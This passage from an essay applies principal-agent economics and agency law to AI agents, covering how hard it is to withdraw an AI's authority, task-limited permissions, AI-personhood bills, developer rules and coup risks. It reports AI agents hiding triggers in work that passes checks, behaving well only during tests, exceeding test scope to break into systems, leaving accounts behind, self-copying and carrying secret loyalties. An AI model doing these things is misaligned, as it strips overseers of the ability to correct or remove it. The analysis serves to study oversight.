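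Aghion and Tirole identify several things that increase an agent's real authority, including an overloaded principal. If the principal supervises twice as many people and her chance of being informed about each falls to 0.1, the agent's choice prevails at least 81% of the time. Urgency has a similar effect, because she loses money while she investigates. Divided ownership often weakens supervision too, since each owner gets only part of the benefit. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad would have gained $3.40 from every $1,000 that better supervision saved the company.

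The model simplifies by assuming that each party knows everything or nothing, and that an informed principal can always reverse the agent's decision for free. Aghion and Tirole relax the second assumption in a variant where the agent acts without prior approval and the principal pays a cost to stop him. If stopping him costs $20,000, she will do so to avoid a $50,000 loss but not a $10,000 one. An agent who makes himself more expensive to overrule therefore makes more of the decisions.

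### How delegated power leaks

Managers have found ways to make it harder for shareholders to challenge them. The managers who controlled a Baltimore gas and electric company felt threatened by a growing group of minority shareholders. According to Means, they broke up the group by setting up a voting trust, in which shareholders hand their votes to trustees. They dissolved the trust a year later, apparently because they no longer needed it.

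Managers can also entrench themselves through ordinary business decisions. In 1989 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model in which managers invest the firm's money in assets that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's. Suppose a chief executive can buy a business worth $11 million under any competent manager, or one worth $10 million if he runs it and $6 million if anyone else does. He has an incentive to buy the second. The shareholders would lose $1 million by that choice and another $4 million if they then replaced him, so he could demand higher pay or more freedom before it became worthwhile to dismiss him, all without taking any of the firm's property. Like the model of formal and real authority, this one identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how often managers act on it.

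In its 2024 report, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, analyzed 1,921 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for. The median case cost $145,000 and lasted a year before discovery. The examiners estimated that a typical organization loses about 5% of its revenue to fraud. This estimate is a judgment by people who investigate fraud for a living, and the 1,921 cases include only frauds that someone caught. Still, at that rate a company with revenue of $10 million would lose $500,000 a year, which is serious but usually much less than it would lose by not hiring anyone.

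In the worst failures of delegation, the agent removes the principal from power. On August 23, 1973, President Salvador Allende of Chile appointed General Augusto Pinochet to command the army. Nineteen days later, the armed forces overthrew Allende. The state owned every tank and aircraft involved, and Allende had just used his formal right to choose the army's commander. Pinochet ruled until 1990 and kept command of the army until 1998.

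### What keeps delegation workable

Most officials, managers and officers don't take over their organisations, even though many have the chance to take something. Honesty is part of the reason, but several practical conditions also limit how much they can gain.

The first is that someone else wants the job. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. forced out Colonel Robert Stewart, the head of Standard Oil of Indiana. Rockefeller's side held about 14.5% of the stock but won 59% of all the votes. Means doubted that a challenger with less money and prestige could have done it with so small a stake. In the same year, shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain removed managers they accused of trying to make customers vegetarian.

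Rivals can also provoke managers into doing more damage. When a group of investors threatened to take control of the steel company Youngstown Sheet & Tube, its managers tried to merge it with a larger competitor. Means thought they would rather give up the company's independence than lose their positions. Cheffins and Bank list takeovers, outside directors and performance pay among the devices that help align managers with shareholders. They cite the collapse in value of companies such as Lehman Brothers and AIG as evidence that these devices left large gaps.

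Courts help a principal who has neither the votes nor a rival candidate. Jensen and Meckling emphasize that firms depend on courts to settle disputes and on the state's police powers to enforce contracts. American law treats disloyalty as a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue, as well as a breach of contract. According to *Agency Actions*, a legal handbook, a principal whose agent breaches his duties can seek many different remedies.

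These remedies deter an agent who has something to lose. A treasurer who steals can lose his house, his career and his freedom, and an official can also lose his pension. When an agent can't pay for the harm he does to others, the law often makes the principal liable too, provided she could have intervened, which gives her a reason to watch him. But a court can only punish people within its reach, and a thief who has left the country or a general who has taken over the government may escape it.

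People also work slowly. A fraud of $145,000 spread over a year comes to about $400 a day, so a monthly check of the accounts has a chance of finding it while the loss is small. A thief who worked a hundred times as fast, as an AI might, could take the same amount in under four days. Nobody works fast enough to personally sign every contract, command every regiment and inspect every invoice, so even a very ambitious agent has to delegate.

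That makes the agent dependent on other people, who can refuse. A finance director who wants to divert a large payment may need a clerk to enter it, a colleague to approve it and a bank to send it. Each may object, report the plan or demand a share, and every additional accomplice makes the plan easier to discover.

In Chile in 1973, the president's authority over the armed forces held once and then failed. In June, about eight weeks before Pinochet became army commander, an armored regiment attacked the presidential palace. The army's commander, General Carlos Prats, put the revolt down within hours because other units obeyed him and the rebels found too few allies. In September the army, navy, air force and national police moved against the president together. His formal authority was the same on both occasions, but in September too few armed people were still willing to act on it.

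## Whether an AI's delegated power stays with its principals

Defenders of a power penalty can accept that ambitious work creates a great deal of power and reply that people can hold all of it. The firm owns the factory, the university owns the samples, and the AI has only a right to act that somebody else can cancel. But having the right to take power back isn't enough, because using that right may fail or do the principal more harm than they can bear. President Allende had formal authority over the commander of his army, who overthrew him in 1973.

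### The withdrawal test

For five cases, the table shows roughly what the AI could still do if the principal withdrew the AI's authority today, and what the principal would lose by withdrawing it.

| Case | What the AI could still do | What withdrawal would cost the principal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra working on Erdős's problems | Nothing, since it had no network connection and each run ended | The price of an unfinished attempt |
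| Luna running Andon Market | Little, once Andon Labs cancels its card, email and bank access and tells its suppliers | Someone else has to order stock and plan shifts |
| Agents in AISI's hacking test | Later agents could use the accounts and files that one agent left behind | Staff have to find and close them |
| An AI defending a company's network | Use any data or passwords it has copied elsewhere | The company has less protection until it finds a replacement |
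| An AI controlling a plant that has no backup | Nothing, if it has no other access | The plant stops |

The AI in the last row keeps nothing, yet it is the hardest to remove. The cost of removing an AI also determines how much misconduct its principal will tolerate. Suppose an owner suspects her purchasing AI of diverting money, and expects to lose $1 million if she is right and does nothing. If replacing the AI costs $50,000, she should replace it once the probability that she is right exceeds 5%. Three years later the AI has no new passwords, but nobody else understands the supplier files, and replacing it would cost $600,000. She should now wait until the probability exceeds 60%.

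An owner can switch an AI off for a day to measure how much withdrawing it would disrupt. It is harder to find out what the AI could still do after being withdrawn, because an AI that meant to keep some power would have reason to behave well during the test. It may also have hidden something in its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists among its security threats an agent that completes its task properly, and so passes its checks, but hides a trigger in the result for later use.

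In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) notes that stopping an AI agent may be impractical if doing so would cause large losses or if the agent can resist. He also quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents may end up like space junk, launched and then forgotten. An owner won't withdraw authority from an agent it has forgotten, so it needs a list of the agents it runs before the test is useful.

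### Which human safeguards carry over

Revoking authority is in one way easier with software than with people. A dismissed shop manager can still bind his employer to a contract with a supplier who hasn't heard the news. An AI that places orders with a digital credential can't use that credential once it is cancelled, even if no one has told the AI. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes such software controls as arguably stronger than the law's control over human agents. The paper emphasizes APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes defined requests of another. If a supplier's API rejects any order above $5,000, the AI can't place a larger one that way, however it interprets its instructions.

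Interface controls work only for actions that pass through the interface. An agent that can write emails can ask a salesperson for a larger order, and AISI's agent pressured a software maintainer without needing his permission. The principal may also have to honor what the AI has already said. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare.

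The punishments for human agents who exceed their authority work poorly on AIs. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. A human agent who spends $150 without authority may owe the extra $50. An AI has no money to repay it and isn't deterred by the threat of prison. Under American common law, an agent must be a person or an organization with legal capacity, so the AI isn't legally an agent.

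Kolt warns that giving an AI something to lose may backfire, because an AI that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent post a financial bond before starting a task and forfeit it for bad work. If the AI itself is to own nothing, the company running it would have to provide the bond, which would give the company a reason to supervise the AI.

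Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence, which no penalty deters. Luna didn't forget the attendance policy out of self-interest.

Human thieves work slowly, which protects their employers, but AI agents don't have this limit. Kolt expects agents that work at superhuman speed and scale to be costly to monitor, and he quotes other legal scholars who find it odd to ask people to check systems designed to outperform them. Other AIs could do the monitoring, but they have the same kinds of faults. Automatic spending limits help more because they act as fast as the agent does.

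AIs may face stronger competition for their jobs than people do. Andon Labs replaced the models running its shops several times, whereas Standard Oil's owners needed an expensive campaign to remove one executive. But several suppliers may sell agents built on the same model, so an owner who dismissed one agent might unknowingly replace it with another that uses that model. Tomašev and colleagues call this dependence on a shared model a cognitive monoculture.

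An AI also has less need for accomplices who might report it, because it may be able to start more agents. Agency law lets a human agent appoint subagents only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. Kolt asks whether an AI's subagents should report only to the AI that created them or also to its principal. If they report only to the AI, the principal may not know which other agents to stop.

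### Permissions that end with the task

Tomašev and colleagues describe how software could enforce the withdrawal of delegated power. An agent doing high-stakes work would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task. If it passed part of the work to another agent, it could hand over only the permissions that part required. Suppose a travel agent program with authority to spend $10,000 gives a hotel-booking agent $2,000, and that agent gives a third one $500 for deposits. If each limit counts against the one above it, the three together can spend no more than $10,000. If each agent instead received a copy of the original permission, together they could spend $30,000.

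If monitoring software detected suspicious behavior or a sudden fall in an agent's reputation, it would cancel permissions along the whole chain at once. At certain points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Agents would also save their partial work in a standard form so that another agent could take over, which would make it easier to withdraw delegated power.

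Nobody has yet built the full system that the framework describes, and existing technical standards lack much of it. MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has no built-in way to restrict an agent to part of a tool, such as letting it read a file but not change it. A2A, a standard for communication between agents, accepts a task marked "completed" without further proof. AP2, a payment standard, lets a principal limit what an agent may spend but has no way to recover money the agent has spent.

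Two features of the framework would make withdrawal harder. Users could withdraw consent at any time "subject to agreement terms or exit penalties", so a contract could impose heavy penalties for leaving. Agents would also gain wider authority as their reputations improved, and an agent dismissed by one principal could take a good reputation to the next, as a human manager can. The agent would therefore keep some power after dismissal, though a public record of misconduct could reduce it.

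Software also can't set exact permissions for a vague assignment. Kolt considers a test for AI proposed by the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which the AI is told to make $1 million from $100,000 on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise. A human agent would have implied authority to fill in such gaps, and sometimes a duty to ask. An AI with the same latitude could collect accounts, data and contacts that no one explicitly granted it.

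### Which principal the AI serves

The person giving instructions is often not the only one with influence over the AI. Riedl and Desai imagine a buyer who wants an item for less than $500. The AI finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the company that supplies the AI has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The buyer may never learn of the cheaper offer, and so would have no reason to withdraw the AI's authority.

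Each buyer loses only $25, but a million such purchases would cost buyers $25 million. The AI's supplier, rather than the AI, gains power from this, because it can direct a great deal of other people's money. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to be loyal as well, since current training aims mainly at helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Kolt thinks loyalty to a single user would be too narrow, because an agent that served its user perfectly could still harm everyone else.

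### Laws on what an AI may own

Some American states have begun to decide who can hold legal power. Fox News reports that Idaho's H.B. 720, from 2022, reserves personhood for human beings. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, which it lists with land, plants and animals.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and prohibiting them from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, told News From The States that courts should hold responsible "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists hearings in October and November 2025, and the bill was still in a House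 committee in April 2026. Missouri legislators have introduced a similar bill.

These rules would strengthen a principal's position in court. Andon Labs' shop would belong to people regardless of what Luna told reporters, and an AI couldn't sue to keep its bank balance. Ohio's ban on AI leadership might also apply to an AI that ran a whole company, though probably not to one that only chose a shop's stock.

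But an AI could control property without legally owning it. Anyone who knows the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents, and Kolt notes that researchers already test whether agents can create such wallets and copy themselves. A company can also own property that an AI directs. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow someone to put a limited liability company under a program's control and then leave it with no human members. Other scholars dispute this, and legislatures could prevent it by requiring every company to have a human member who can dismiss its managers.

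Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for the opposite policy, which is to let advanced AIs own property and make enforceable contracts. They think this would give AIs a reason to cooperate with people, since both sides would have something to lose by fighting. The policy would also provide the remedies that agency law lacks against AI. But people would no longer hold all the power, and the policy would create the conflict of interest that Kolt warns about.

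### What developers tell their models

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways, and not to undermine its principals' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. It also asks Claude to show restraint with the power it has and to refuse power it shouldn't be given. Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own, but wants to avoid granting them high-stakes power that people can't take back.

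OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says in its September 2025 edition that models must not pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown or accumulate computing power, data, credentials or other resources as goals in themselves. This doesn't cover an agent that collects passwords because they help with its task, so a separate rule matters more for the critics' argument. Under that rule, an agent and its user agree on which subgoals it may pursue, what it may spend and which tools it may use. The agreement must set a limit on time, cost or computing power, after which the agent stops unless an authorized person renews its authority.

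Both documents allow an AI to hold a great deal of power if the right person grants it, which suits valuable work better than a power penalty that compares everything with doing nothing. The OpenAI rule also makes expiry the default, so a forgotten agent should stop by itself.

Written rules constrain a model only as far as its training gets it to follow them. Both companies had published their rules before the 2026 incidents in which their models broke into real organizations' systems during tests, in some cases after recognizing that this was out of scope. The rules therefore work best alongside permissions that the model can't change.

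### When people keep only the formal authority

AI may pass the withdrawal test at every firm that uses it and still leave people with little control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and each replacement can be a reasonable choice by whoever makes it. Losses in one area also spread to others, since companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws.

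Suppose 1,000 firms use AI for their accounts, and each would need ten experienced bookkeepers to manage without it. If 500 bookkeepers are looking for work, any one firm can switch off its AI within a week, so each owner would truthfully report that withdrawal was easy. But if a fault forced all the firms to switch off at once, they would need 10,000 bookkeepers.

One reply is that real authority can pass to an AI without harm if the AI wants what its principal wants. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed agent whose interests match the principal's makes the choice she would have made with the same information. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a firm's interests may differ from those of people in general. An AI acting loyally for a firm may dismiss staff to cut costs because a competitor has done so, and many such AIs could together produce an economy that few people would have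 chosen.

People also have influence apart from their work. Retired people no longer produce much, but governments take care not to offend them because they vote. If votes continue to count, citizens could tax the profits of automated firms and regulate what the AIs do. This reply is strongest in established democracies and weaker where a government already relies on oil revenue and needs little from its citizens in taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put other governments in roughly that position.

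The remaining reply is to keep people capable, even when that costs more. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people may lose their skills as AI does the routine work, and may have only nominal authority over decisions they no longer understand. They suggest sometimes giving people tasks that an AI could do more cheaply. They would also make reviewers justify approving uncertain or important decisions but let routine ones through, because people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit.

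Keeping people on part of the work could be expensive. If people do 5% of a firm's accounts at ten times the AI's cost, the total is 45% higher than if the AI did them all. As with backup power plants, competition would discourage the expense unless a rule bound every firm. But if the AI has cut the cost of the work by nine-tenths, the firm would still pay only about a seventh of what it paid when people did everything.

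### When the power stays with a few people

Delegated power can also be dangerous when it stays with the principals, if there are very few of them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help one person or a small group seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They identify three main risks: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

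Coup plotters have always needed many other people to cooperate, as the rebels in Chile found in June 1973. If a coup needs 20 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. If AIs that never refuse fill 18 of those posts, the plotters need only two people, and the chance that both go along is 81%.

Penalizing AIs for gaining power wouldn't stop people from using them to seize power illegitimately, because the AIs need not gain any power themselves. Making AIs easy to command and replace could make such seizures easier. The main proposed safeguards are for developers to train AI systems to refuse to help, whoever asks, and for independent experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties. Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and to think of itself as one of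 the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have required.

Suppose, in the example, that one model fills all 18 posts, every copy makes the same decision, and the model refuses nine times out of ten. The plotters' chance of success is then about 8%, lower than when people held the posts. A single model's refusal could thus replace the separate consciences of 18 people, but someone who secretly altered that model would remove all 18 objections. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want governments to buy military systems from several developers and to spread access to powerful AI.

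An AI that refuses orders has some influence, as a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd does, and critics might object that it has taken power from its principals. But it can refuse and still let people switch it off, so it keeps no power that they can't take back. If the orders came from plotters, they can then look for another model that obeys, and the outcome depends on whether the people who control the other models have agreed that those models should also refuse such orders.
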